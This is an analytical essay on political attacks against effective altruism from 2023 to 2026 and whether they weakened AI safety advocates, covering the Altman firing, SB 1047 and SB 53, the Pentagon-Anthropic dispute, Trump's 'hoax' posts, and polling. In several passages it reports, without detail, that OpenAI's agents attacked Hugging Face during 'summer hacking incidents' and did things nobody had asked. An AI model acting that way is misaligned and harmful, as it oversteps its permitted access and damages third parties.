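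On 17 November 2023, a month after the first Politico report, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They gave no examples, so others offered their own explanations. Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, blamed the directors' "religion" of effective altruism, which he said could have set back the benefits of AI for the whole world.

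Two of the four OpenAI directors did have ties to the movement. Helen Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, and Tasha McCauley had been a trustee of Effective Ventures in Britain. The other two, Ilya Sutskever and Adam D'Angelo, were not known as effective altruists. Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, later testified that he had written the directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. Toner has said that the board learned about the release of ChatGPT from Twitter.

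OpenAI then hired the law firm WilmerHale to review Altman's firing. In March 2024 the company announced the firm's finding that trust between Altman and the board had broken down, and that the directors hadn't acted out of concern about the safety of OpenAI's products or the pace of its work. OpenAI had taken Altman back by then and had an interest in closing the matter. Still, the finding contradicts the claim that the directors were trying to stop progress because they believed in an AI apocalypse.

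Effective altruism may have played a smaller part in Altman's dismissal from OpenAI than talk of a fanatical board suggests. Directors who joined the board because they feared catastrophe would probably mind more than others if a chief executive misled them about safety. But investors had a strong interest in blaming fanaticism. OpenAI was preparing a sale of employees' shares that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale at risk. Investors could simply demand Altman back if fanatics had removed him, but if he had misled his board, they would have had to ask whether he might be misleading them too.

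### California's SB 1047

The next fight was over SB 1047, a bill that Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced in February 2024. It covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan and keep the ability to shut a model down. The state could have sued them if a model caused mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage.

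OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz all opposed the bill, and all of them would have borne its costs directly or through their investments. Some opponents attacked the bill's origins as well as its contents. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, blamed "a handful of delusional think-tanks" for spreading what he called the illusion of existential risk. He didn't name effective altruism, but people in the industry knew whom he meant.

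One of the bill's three sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research charity that had received several million dollars from Open Philanthropy. Critics also discovered that the charity's director, Dan Hendrycks, had helped to found a company that tested AI systems for safety and might gain customers from such a law. He gave up his stake. This was probably the most useful attack in the dispute, because critics identified a specific conflict of interest that one person could remove.

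The bill's supporters included Elon Musk, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and two of the most cited computer scientists, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. That range doesn't fit very well with the broader suggestion that the bill belonged to a sect. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it regulated models by size and cost, whether or not anyone used them for something risky, and he did not mention the movement.

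### David Sacks and the "Doomer Industrial Complex"

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and podcaster, took the argument into the White House when he became President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of spreading fear to achieve "regulatory capture", which means getting a regulator to serve a company's interests. The next month, according to Fortune (2025), he blamed public distrust of AI on a $1 billion plot by a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist billionaires, including Sam Bankman-Fried. He has described their ultimate aim as "Global AI Governance", a seizure of power by bureaucrats and globalist institutions.

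Sacks's figure of a billion dollars is believable, since Open Philanthropy committed $519 million to its main AI safety programmes in 2024 and 2025 alone. The word "plot" is harder to justify, because the organisation publishes many of its grants and much of the money pays for technical research. The claim about Bankman-Fried's role is out of date, since his Future Fund collapsed three years before Sacks spoke.

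Sacks's charge of regulatory capture has some basis, since large companies sometimes welcome rules that their smaller rivals can't afford, and the movement has close ties to Anthropic. But SB 1047 would have been an odd way to burden smaller rivals, because it exempted anyone who spent less than $100 million on training a model. President Trump has since asked why AI companies want regulation that will drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy", which contradicts Sacks's claim that the rules would benefit Anthropic.

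In November 2025 The New York Times reported that Sacks held stakes in more than 400 companies with ties to AI while he was advising the president. His spokeswoman said that he had followed the ethics rules. He may sincerely believe that regulation would let China take the lead in AI. But anyone who distrusts Anthropic's warnings about AI because of its shares has the same kind of reason to distrust Sacks's reassurances.

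On 6 November 2025, the Washington Examiner published another article about Horizon, *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Its reporter, Robert Schmad, found that Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices, six in Democratic ones, and others in the White House and the Departments of Defense and Commerce. Several had moved on to permanent government jobs. His main concern was export controls, the rules that keep the most advanced American chips out of China. According to Horizon's own profiles, one fellow had supported such controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and another had researched them at the Commerce Department.

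Schmad's most striking example was Jim Banks, a Republican senator from Indiana who hosted a fellow and then introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would make chipmakers serve American customers before foreign ones. Schmad asked whether the fellow had shaped the bill, and Banks's office didn't reply. The question was worth asking, but the sequence of events doesn't show that the fellow influenced the bill. Many Republicans wanted to keep chips from China independently of effective altruists, and Nvidia, which wanted to sell chips there, would have lost the most from the bill.

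Horizon answered that it takes no policy positions, doesn't screen fellows for their ideology, and leaves their work to the offices that host them. An anonymous source close to the institute told Schmad that some fellows were sceptical of effective altruism. That is weak evidence, but some fellows have published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI and against burdensome regulation.

A week later, the Washington Examiner followed this with an article on a fellowship for journalists, and in May 2026 it published one on Humans First, a group that campaigns on AI among Trump's supporters. Sacks called the group a front for effective altruists who wanted to turn conservatives against the industry. One member, a conservative and an effective altruist, was angry at the suggestion that a person couldn't be both.

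### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In February 2026 the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, demanded that Anthropic let it use the company's AI models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that choose and kill their targets without a human decision. On 27 February the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, accused the company of using the "sanctimonious rhetoric" of effective altruism to "strong-arm" the military into submission, and mocked its "defective altruism". He declared Anthropic a risk to the department's supply chain, a label the government had normally reserved for companies linked to foreign adversaries.

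News reports in September quoted these words beside the administration's newer attacks, but Hegseth was talking about a contract, which had little to do with warnings of extinction. Anthropic had refused his terms, and he could reasonably argue that a supplier shouldn't decide how the armed forces operate. Invoking the movement adds nothing to that argument. People worry about surveillance and autonomous weapons for many reasons. OpenAI signed its own agreement with the department within hours and said it had secured protections on the same two subjects.

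Blaming an ideology helped Hegseth because it made Anthropic's objections sound like the strange beliefs of a small group. If he had said only that the company objected to mass surveillance of Americans, many of the president's supporters might have sided with Anthropic.

### September 2026

Opponents' attacks on the movement became a public campaign in the week after Dario Amodei called for a slower pace on 12 September. Americans were already uneasy because OpenAI's agents had attacked the code-sharing site Hugging Face and Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic. *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan, 2026) quotes Coxon as writing of AI developers' fear that their work could kill everyone, "This is not a marketing stunt."

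Technology shares fell when markets opened on Monday 14 September, and Trump responded with six posts on his social network, quoted in RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026). He called himself "the Hoax Buster", compared the fear of AI to the "Global Warming Scam" and the investigation into his links with Russia, and described a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president with a high IQ, and accused Amodei of pretending to be a "perfect little angel".

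That afternoon Trump telephoned Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who was being interviewed on stage at a conference run by Sacks's podcast, All-In. Compton (2026), in *Trump calls Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang during summit*, described the call as a surprise. Trump told the audience over speakerphone that "the robots will not be taking over". Huang agreed that the fear was a hoax, but praised an Anthropic whistleblower at the same event, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump phoned Jensen Huang onstage at the All-In Summit*.

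Nobody can yet show whether AI will destroy humanity, but the claim that somebody invented the fear is easier to check. OpenAI itself disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, and it had no reason to make up a story in which its own models broke into another company. Trump also said only China was happy about the warnings, but the day before, China's minister of state security had published his own warning that AI endangered the country.

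Trump's posts blamed Democrats, company heads and traitors in general, but Pentagon officials singled out effective altruism. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reported that within a day the department had posted a picture of Trump with a raised fist and the words "Americanism, not effective altruism". *P(doom)* (Mathur, 2026) described a similar image with a promise that the United States would "NEVER be an effective altruist country". Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from "a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian", and called the ideology dangerous.

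The post came from the account of the department's chief technology officer, a title Michael holds. He had also led the negotiations with Anthropic in February and had called Amodei a liar with a God complex. The department's slogan and Michael's interview both came from an office that had been fighting the movement's best-known company for seven months, so they were hardly independent judgments. Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*, described the posts as part of an organised effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy.

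The most developed version of the case appeared the same Monday in The Free Press. In *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings*, Sankar (2026) called effective altruism "the unseen force driving AI safety discourse" and said its followers wanted to restrict Americans' access to the most important technology of the century. Shyam Sankar is the chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells AI software to the armed forces. He compared the movement to Lenin's vanguard, a small group of revolutionaries who believed they understood the future and could force everyone else to obey.

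Sankar was right that effective altruists give no extra weight to people for living in the same country, and that some of them care a great deal about shrimp. He also had a point about visibility, since members who avoid the label have made the movement's influence harder to see. The comparison with Lenin is much weaker, because Lenin took power by force, whereas effective altruists fund researchers, pay fellows who work for elected politicians, and ask legislatures to pass laws. They may have too much influence for such a small group, as some members think, but a senator can ignore a fellow's advice. Sankar's company would lose business if governments slowed the use of AI, though that doesn't make his argument wrong.

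About a week later, a memo against the movement began circulating in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* that an outside political adviser to Trump had written it. The adviser claimed that effective altruism had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and put "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families" and possible machine minds over Americans. The memo named Dario and Daniela Amodei among the people who had built the movement's network. It also mentioned abortion, veganism and Bankman-Fried.

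The slogan about foreigners misstates the movement's view by changing "equally" to "over". The adviser could have attacked the real view, since many Americans would also reject "equally" because they think a country should put its own people first. Trump's allies also described Dario Amodei as a founding father of the movement. He took its giving pledge early on but didn't found it, and he has said in interviews that he isn't a member.

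Trump and his allies had several reasons to want a villain. Shares in AI companies were supporting the stock market, and voters were turning against data centres weeks before the midterm elections. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) added that Trump had come to see the AI boom as his own achievement, and calls for caution as an attempt to take it from him. Sacks and his co-hosts had suggested that the alarm was a "psyop" (a coordinated psychological operation) timed for the election.

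The movement's obscurity made it a convenient target. Only one or two Americans in a hundred could say what effective altruism was, so its opponents could shape almost everyone else's first impression of it. The same campaign would have been harder to run against Altman and Musk, who had asked for the same slowdown but whom the public already knew.

### Who pays, and who knows whom

The public has good reason to ask who pays for advice on AI. A congressional aide whose salary comes from a foundation may hesitate to recommend something the foundation dislikes, even if nobody asks her to hold back. This concern involves a specific person, payment and decision, and disclosure or a different source of money can reduce it. An accuser who relies on guilt by association shows no such conflict of interest, but concludes that whatever someone says about AI is wrong because they know, once worked with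 or share one opinion with a disreputable person.

A simple way to tell them apart is to take the movement's name out of a complaint and see what remains.

Much of the complaint about Horizon still stands. A foundation with strong views on AI regulation helped to pay people who were working on AI regulation, which would deserve attention if Microsoft had done it. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight told the Washington Examiner that it was a conflict of interest. He described the fellows as staff of the AI industry, which seems wrong about the funding, because Horizon says it accepts no money from companies or governments, according to fundsforNGOs. But the claim that the fellows carry out a movement's orders is based almost entirely on effective altruism's name.

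Horizon's critics have mostly missed a better complaint, which is that public records don't show who directed most of its grant money. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which draws on tax filings, lists about $30.1 million in grants to Horizon between 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, gave $11.8 million of it under its own name. Another $17.4 million, or 58 per cent of the total, came through three large sponsors of donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts whose owners can choose a grant without appearing in the public record. Some of those owners could hold shares in an AI company, and a senator with a Horizon fellow in his office couldn't find out from the filings. Horizon could largely answer the complaint by naming everyone who gives it more than, say, $50,000.

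The White House memo holds up much worse, because only one serious point remains without the movement's name. Anthropic's president is married to a man who used to run the largest funder of AI safety, and people who follow that funder's advice should know it. The adviser called these ties "the Anthropic knot", and they are worth examining. But Curi and Caputo noted that the memo didn't directly tie Dario Amodei to abortion, veganism or rights for digital minds. He is connected to them only through the movement's name.

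Critics on the left sometimes do the same. Émile Torres and Timnit Gebru coined the term "TESCREAL" for a bundle of seven ideologies, including effective altruism and transhumanism (the belief that people should use technology to surpass their biological limits). Asterisk's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* objected that Torres treats anyone who holds one of these beliefs as holding all of them, although many effective altruists worry about AI without being transhumanists.

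A group's past can be relevant even when no money is involved. Duncan, a software engineer, recounted the rationalist community's history of abusive experiments and race science because its former members were now asking the public to trust them about AI. Raising that history is fair where the public has to rely on their judgment, as with a claim that extinction is 20 per cent likely. The history matters much less for claims that outsiders can check. For example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and that fact doesn't depend on the reputation of the people who had predicted something like it.

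The movement's opponents usually describe its money without mentioning anyone else's. The sums below are not all for the same purpose, but they give an idea of the scale.

| Money | Amount | When |
|---|---|---|
| Grants to Horizon in tax filings | $30 million | 2022–2024 |
| Federal lobbying by Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft | nearly $69 million | 2022 |
| Raised by Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president | $125 million | 2025 |
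| Anthropic's donation to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards | $20 million | February 2026 |
| Open Philanthropy's commitments to its main AI safety programmes | $351 million | 2025 |

Horizon received about $10 million a year, roughly a seventh of the figure Lazzaro gave for the five companies' lobbying in 2022. That comparison slightly understates the movement's relative spending, because the companies also lobby about taxes, privacy and competition law. The comparison with Open Philanthropy's $351 million overstates it, since much of that money pays for laboratory research and training that senators never see. The movement therefore looks small beside the industry in lobbyists and election money, but large in experts. An official who wants independent advice on AI safety may find that many of the people qualified to give it have taken the same foundation's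 money, which is a better reason for concern than anything in the memo.

### The replies

On 20 October, Peter Singer answered the administration's attacks. He pointed out that donors following GiveWell's advice had directed $1.4 billion to charities expected to save more than 340,000 lives, while the administration had made cuts to foreign aid that researchers think have probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths. He rejected the label "AI doomer" and said that AI could go well. He also argued that effective altruists had warned a decade ago that AI might not follow people's wishes, and that the summer's hacking incidents had proved them right.

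The lives saved are a strong answer to anyone who calls the movement inhuman, but not to questions about Horizon or Anthropic. The incidents support the old warning that AI systems would do things nobody had asked for. They are weaker evidence for the warning about extinction that many of the same people gave.

Abi Olvera had replied on 8 October that critics were judging the movement by its loudest minority, and listed work that they seldom mention. Effective altruists helped to get dangerous pesticides banned in poor countries, where many people use them to kill themselves; in Sri Lanka, such bans cut suicides by about 70 per cent. They also paid for the final trial of a malaria vaccine and were the first big funders of the American campaign to build more housing. Olvera observed that many people now join AI safety because they are worried about AI, without caring about effective altruism,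 and that the two are becoming separate movements. If so, criticism of effective altruism does not apply to a growing share of the people it is meant to discredit. The two movements still share a funder, so questions about funding apply to both.

Coefficient Giving's most direct answer to the charge of hidden influence is still Levine's 2023 defence of the separation between the funder, then called Open Philanthropy, and the fellows. The funder's chief executive, Alexander Berger, has since been open about paying for much of the movement's infrastructure, which at least makes it hard to accuse him of hiding the connection. In 2025, CEA decided to keep the movement's name and repair its reputation, and the Pentagon later tested that plan much more severely than Zachary Robinson can have expected.

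The administration's other opponents showed the movement limited sympathy. A Democratic donor with money in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs are "crazy" and "dangerous". Futrelle (2026), in the Nation article *What’s the Matter With Effective Altruism?*, ridiculed the Pentagon's conspiracy theory, but then argued that the movement's real excesses were far worse than gloom about AI. Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, wrote that the White House was hostile to "both effectiveness and altruism", but also that Silicon Valley's elite had embraced the movement because it justified their wealth and power.

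In September, the Pentagon accused the movement of standing in the AI industry's way. In November, Williams argued that the movement was too close to AI companies to stop them, much the same complaint that Raji and other critics quoted by Politico had made in 2023.

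## Has the reputation reduced the influence of AI safety advocates?

Since FTX collapsed, AI safety advocates have won state laws, raised a great deal of money and gained wide public agreement, so effective altruism's bad reputation can't have ended their influence. It has probably still reduced it, mostly with particular officials and employers. Nobody has measured by how much, and we can't tell from the public record because too many other things changed in the same years.

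A bad name could reduce their influence in at least four ways:

- Listeners give a warning less weight because of who is giving it.
- People who agree with the advocates avoid being seen with them.
- Officials refuse to meet them or appoint them.
- Donors and recruits go elsewhere.

AI safety advocates can lose access to policymakers who still believe them. A senator may believe everything a researcher tells her and still not want to be seen meeting him, in case a reporter asks who pays him.

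### How distrust weakens a warning

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that some danger is real, and a researcher she trusts warns her about it. She thinks he would give this warning 80 per cent of the time if the danger were real and 20 per cent of the time if it weren't, so the warning is four times as likely if the danger is real. She therefore multiplies her initial odds of 1 to 9 by four, which gives 4 to 9, a probability of 4/13, or about 31 per cent.

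Now suppose she has heard that the researcher belongs to a movement that sees doom everywhere. She thinks such a person would give the warning 90 per cent of the time if the danger were real and 60 per cent of the time if it weren't. The ratio is now only 1.5, so the odds become 1.5 to 9 and her estimate rises to about 14 per cent, even though his arguments and the danger are the same as before.

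| Whom she hears (numbers invented) | Combined ratio | Her estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1 | 10% |
| A distrusted researcher | 1.5 | 14% |
| A trusted researcher | 4 | 31% |
| Both, if they judged independently | 6 | 40% |
| Two trusted researchers, if they judged independently | 16 | 64% |

She can think he is sincere and still learn little from his warning, if he would have given it almost regardless of the evidence. If he really is like that, 14 per cent is the right answer, and he has lost only influence he shouldn't have had. Her distrust does damage when he is as careful as the researcher she trusts and she doesn't know it.

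The lower rows help to explain the autumn of 2026. When the heads of AI companies began giving the same warning as effective altruists, people could take it seriously without trusting effective altruists. But a second warning counts for much less if the second speaker got the idea from the first. If the public believed that Dario Amodei was repeating the movement's doctrine, his warning would no longer count as independent support, which may be partly why Trump's allies called him a founder of the movement.

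Psychologists have long known that people discount distrusted sources. In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss (1951) gave students identical articles attributed to different sources. One article, about whether atomic submarines were practical, was attributed to either the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer or the Soviet newspaper Pravda. Immediately afterwards, a net 23 per cent of readers who trusted the source had moved towards the article's view, against about 7 per cent of those who didn't. Four weeks later the gap had disappeared, apparently because readers remembered the argument better than who had made it. This is mildly encouraging for distrusted advocates, though officials who regularly read hostile articles about them will keep being reminded of their reputation.

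Knowing who paid for research can have a similar effect, even on experts. Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues (2012), in *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, showed 269 doctors summaries of invented drug trials. The odds that a doctor would be willing to prescribe the drug were about half as high when a drug company had paid for the trial as when the National Institutes of Health had. The effect held even for rigorous trials. Coefficient Giving sells nothing, so its funding probably harms a study's credibility less than a drug company's would. Still, a congressional aide may trust a study of AI risk less after learning that Coefficient Giving paid for it, however good the study is.

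The closest thing to a test with AI comes from focus groups. Participants in the first round described in Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) heard a script that cited Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Amodei, and tended to treat the dangers as conjecture. For the second round, the researchers replaced the three names with the story of OpenAI's agents attacking Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard of it, many were horrified, and the change had "a sizable persuasive effect". This is consistent with people discounting famous names and responding to real events. But because the researchers removed the names and added the story at the same time, the story might have worked just as well with the names left in.

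None of this tests effective altruism itself. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed a Harvard audience before and after a book talk that March, but everyone heard the same speakers. A proper test on the public would be easy enough to run. Researchers could give 3,000 people the same warning about AI, telling a third that it came from a university scientist, a third that it came from a scientist with a grant from an effective altruist foundation, and a third nothing about its source. With 1,000 people in each group, a gap between two groups of more than about 4 percentage points would be unlikely to arise by chance. But the researchers would have to explain what an effective altruist is, and the wording could easily decide the result.

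Some people in AI safety have worried more broadly that the public sees the cause as belonging to nerdy white men. Surveys of Americans offer little evidence for this. Women have been more likely than men to expect harm from AI and to support pausing and regulating it.

### Jobs, allies and money

In 2024 a member of the EA Forum reported hearing of several people who had been refused jobs in AI policy because of their history in the movement, and described strong hostility from OpenAI and the venture capital firms Andreessen Horowitz and Founders Fund. Another member asked whether employers had given the candidates this reason or it was just what everyone in the policy world said. The question matters because employers seldom explain rejections, and a disappointed candidate may prefer to blame their link to the movement. But an employer who did reject people for this reason would have no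 reason to admit it, so we would hear only rumours whether or not it was happening.

Even a false rumour could do harm. If young researchers believe that mentioning effective altruism on their CV will keep them from getting a job in government, they will leave it out or avoid the movement altogether. Leaving it out does AI safety very little harm, since the researcher still takes the job, but AI safety could lose a good recruit if the researcher avoids the movement.

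In March 2024 VentureBeat reported that staff at the National Institute of Standards and Technology were threatening to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher with ties to effective altruism, to the government's new AI Safety Institute. The Commerce Department made him the institute's head of AI safety the following month. His association with the movement provoked opposition but didn't prevent his appointment. However, he was one of the most respected researchers in his field, and a less distinguished candidate with the same ties might have been rejected before any journalist heard about it.

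The Horizon fellowships also suggest that AI safety advocates have kept some influence. Politico reported on the fellowships' funding in 2023. Some offices may have turned fellows away, but by November 2025 Horizon had placed nine in Republican congressional offices.

It is harder to tell whether allies have kept their distance. According to Forlini, some people feared that the administration's attacks would break up the common ground that Republicans and Democrats were quietly finding on AI rules. The fear is reasonable, because a Republican who supports safety testing now risks sounding like someone her own government calls un-American. But she could also support the tests while denouncing effective altruism, which would hurt the movement without hurting AI safety.

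Research on other charities suggests that scandals at some charities can reduce trust in the rest. In 2015 British newspapers accused several large charities of hounding elderly donors, and Kids Company, a children's charity with famous supporters, collapsed. The Charity Commission's surveys found that the public's average trust in charities fell from 6.7 out of 10 in 2014 to 5.7 in 2016, although the vast majority of charities had done nothing wrong. Yet donations did not fall. The Charities Aid Foundation estimated that people gave £9.7 billion in 2016, up from £9.6 billion in 2015.

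The comparison is imperfect. Everyone knows what a charity is, so a scandal at one can affect opinions of the rest, whereas most people who hear a warning about AI don't know that the speaker's salary has any connection with FTX. Total giving can also hide losses at particular charities. But the comparison is a reminder that less trust doesn't always mean less money, and AI safety is an extreme case. Losing FTX's money was a serious blow, but it happened because Bankman-Fried was bankrupt, not because donors disapproved of him. Coefficient Giving has since increased its spending on AI safety several times over, though its founders were unlikely to be put off by the movement's name.

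Recruits may have to worry about being associated with AI companies. A forum member argued that people in AI safety should think twice before joining these companies, because the public would come to hate them within a few years. The argument got a poor reception at the time. In September 2026, 74 per cent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Far more people know about AI companies than about effective altruism, so a safety advocate who speaks to the public may now have more to fear from a link to Anthropic than from a link to the movement.

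### Laws won and lost

If the movement's name were poison, one would expect bills associated with it to fail. Their record since 2024 is mixed.

| Contest | Result | Other likely causes |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California, September 2024 | The governor vetoed it | Developers faced lawsuits over disasters, and OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it |
| Ban on enforcing state AI laws, US Senate, July 2025 | Senators removed it from a budget bill, 99 to 1 | State officials from both parties wanted to keep their powers |
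| SB 53, California, September 2025 | Became law | It was milder, and Anthropic supported it |
| RAISE Act, New York, December 2025 | Became law after changes | California had already passed a similar law |
| Order against state AI laws, White House, December 2025 | Trump signed it | Companies wanted a single national rule |

The two California bills make the best comparison. Scott Wiener wrote both, two of SB 1047's three sponsors also sponsored SB 53, and Gavin Newsom vetoed the first and signed the second exactly a year later. The movement's reputation can't have improved much in that year, but the bill's content did change. SB 1047 would have let the state sue developers over catastrophic harm, while SB 53 mainly makes the largest developers publish their plans for preventing it, report serious incidents and protect whistle-blowers. After his veto, Newsom had asked a group of experts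 for advice, and they recommended more transparency. This suggests that he cared much more about what the bill would do than about who was behind it.

The reputation may still have done harm that the comparison doesn't reveal. Perhaps the sponsors asked for less in 2025 because they expected people to suspect their motives, in which case a bad reputation helped to weaken the law, even though its passage counts as a victory. But the veto and the companies' opposition were obvious reasons to ask for less, and they would have applied even to sponsors with a good reputation.

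New York's RAISE Act followed much the same course. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. The act requires the largest AI developers to have safety plans and report serious incidents.

In Washington, the fight has been over federal pre-emption, which would block such state laws. The House of Representatives approved a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws in May 2025, and the Senate removed it on 1 July. Safety advocates welcomed the vote but could hardly claim credit for it, since governors, state attorneys general, musicians and children's charities had also opposed the ban. Supporters of pre-emption tried to attach it to the annual defence bill that December and failed again. Trump then signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI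 laws in court and threatening to withhold some broadband money from states that kept them. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so SB 53 survived it. The order also gave David Sacks, who had blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's distrust of AI, a leading part in drafting the law that the White House would ask Congress to pass.

Campaign spending makes election results even harder to interpret. If Leading the Future, the AI industry's $125 million political fund, spends several million dollars against a candidate who favours AI safeguards and he loses, nobody can tell how many votes he lost because of the spending and how many because someone called him a doomer.

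### Public worry during the attacks

Forlini wrote on 23 September 2026 that hostility to AI seemed to have grown since the administration began attacking the movement, and cited the Politico poll in which 63 per cent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. But the pollsters questioned their 2,064 adults between 13 and 15 September, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). They started the day after Amodei called for a slower pace and the day before Trump began posting about hoaxes, and finished before anyone reported the White House memo. The poll can't show the campaign's effect on opinion because it was taken as the campaign was starting.

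The 63 per cent also combines quite different opinions: 17 per cent thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20 per cent called the risk "significant" and 26 per cent called it moderate. Forty-eight per cent said AI was "good enough" and wanted to pause development to reduce the risks, while 31 per cent wanted it to continue.

Later polls show that worry stayed high. In CBS News's *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), released on 18 September, most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and wanted development slowed but not stopped. In Quinnipiac's poll, released on 30 September, 73 per cent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and 86 per cent wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed them down. In October, Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too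 fast* (2026) reported that people in both parties were concerned and had little confidence in either party to manage AI. Most Americans evidently didn't believe the president, who had been calling the danger a hoax for more than a fortnight.

It is less clear whether worry rose. YouGov (2026) had found in May that 71 per cent thought AI was moving too fast, compared with 64 per cent in October's poll, but a different organisation ran that poll and may have asked the question differently. The best comparison is a question that Quinnipiac asked in both March and September. In September, 53 per cent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, "little changed" from March. The attacks may still have had an effect, because the hacking incidents and the company heads' warnings may have pushed the figure up while the president pushed it down. Americans had also been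 turning against AI before any of this. The Bentley-Gallup survey found that attitudes cooled in 2026, especially among young adults, after improving for two years.

The gap between the parties, which the average does not show, is also growing, and any effect of the attacks is most likely to appear there. In the Economist/YouGov poll of 18 to 21 September, 53 per cent of Democrats, 45 per cent of independents and 29 per cent of Republicans called the risks of AI "very serious", according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). In May the parties had been only 9 points apart on whether AI was moving too fast, though that statement is easier to agree with.

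YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* covers a longer period. In 2023, 42 per cent of liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives were concerned about AI causing the end of humanity. By September 2026, the figures were 61 per cent and 44 per cent. If conservatives would otherwise have moved as liberals did, something has held them back by about 20 points. But liberals may have become more worried partly because Trump was promoting AI, in which case their views are a poor guide to what conservatives would have thought without him. The two groups also diverged over three years, while the Pentagon's posts about effective altruism were at most a few weeks old. Trump's enthusiasm for AI is a much more likely cause than effective altruism, which hardly any conservatives had heard of.

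The opinions behind all these figures are, for many people, not firmly held. People who have never thought about whether AI could end humanity will still answer a pollster, and a politician they trust may easily change their minds. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported on a poll of 3,008 registered voters from early that summer. Twenty-seven per cent of voters thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but most of them, 25 per cent of all voters, did not rank AI among their two most important issues. Only about 7 per cent of those who thought extinction likely ranked AI that highly, hardly more than the 6 per cent of all voters who did.

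That was before the summer's incidents came to light, and AI may matter more to voters now. But if politicians don't expect to lose votes over AI, public worry won't help safety advocates much, and the opinions of a few officials will matter a good deal more.

### The public or the officials?

Some people conclude that the attacks failed because most Americans don't know what effective altruism is. Others reply that the attacks only had to persuade the people who make the decisions. The earlier example shows how they could both be right. Suppose 100 members of the public hear a warning, and the two who know of the movement distrust it. The group's average estimate of the danger will be 30.4 per cent instead of 30.8. If 60 of 100 officials know of the movement and distrust it, their average falls to about 21 per cent.

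The reputation could also change the result of a close vote by swaying a few officials, which no opinion poll would detect. If 12 members of a 20-member committee would support a safety bill that needs 11 votes, and two of them change sides because they don't want to be seen helping effective altruists, the bill fails by one vote.

The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic shows how far officials' views can differ from the public's. About a week after Pete Hegseth accused the company of using effective altruist rhetoric, YouGov (2026) found that Americans were more likely to support than to oppose limits on how the armed forces used AI tools. The Pentagon punished Anthropic even though the public broadly agreed with the company, so Hegseth clearly didn't need the public to dislike effective altruism in order to act.

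But he might have done the same if the movement had never existed, since he wanted a supplier to accept his terms. Sacks was an investor who opposed most regulation of AI, and he would probably have opposed SB 53 whoever had sponsored it. To show that the movement's reputation changed a decision, we would need an official who was open to the advocates' arguments but turned against them because of their ties to the movement. Such officials very likely exist, but none has come forward, and a senator who dropped a bill to avoid embarrassment would have little reason to say so. The officials who attack the movement loudest mostly had other reasons to reject its advice.

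The attacks may still have been useful to the people making them. Advocates who spend their meetings answering questions about Bankman-Fried and shrimp welfare have less time to explain the dangers of AI, so they lose influence even if nobody changes their mind.

Nobody can separate these effects using the events of 2026, because the hacking incidents, Jacob Coxon's resignation, the company heads' call for a slowdown, the president's attacks and an election campaign all came within a few months. If advocates gained influence that autumn, they might have gained more with a better reputation, or their gains might have come entirely from events unrelated to their reputation.

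### Groups from outside the movement

The record of groups without the effective altruist name is one way to judge how much the name has hurt AI safety advocates. Williams wants "humanists" to take over the campaign from effective altruists, and several groups have already tried something like this.

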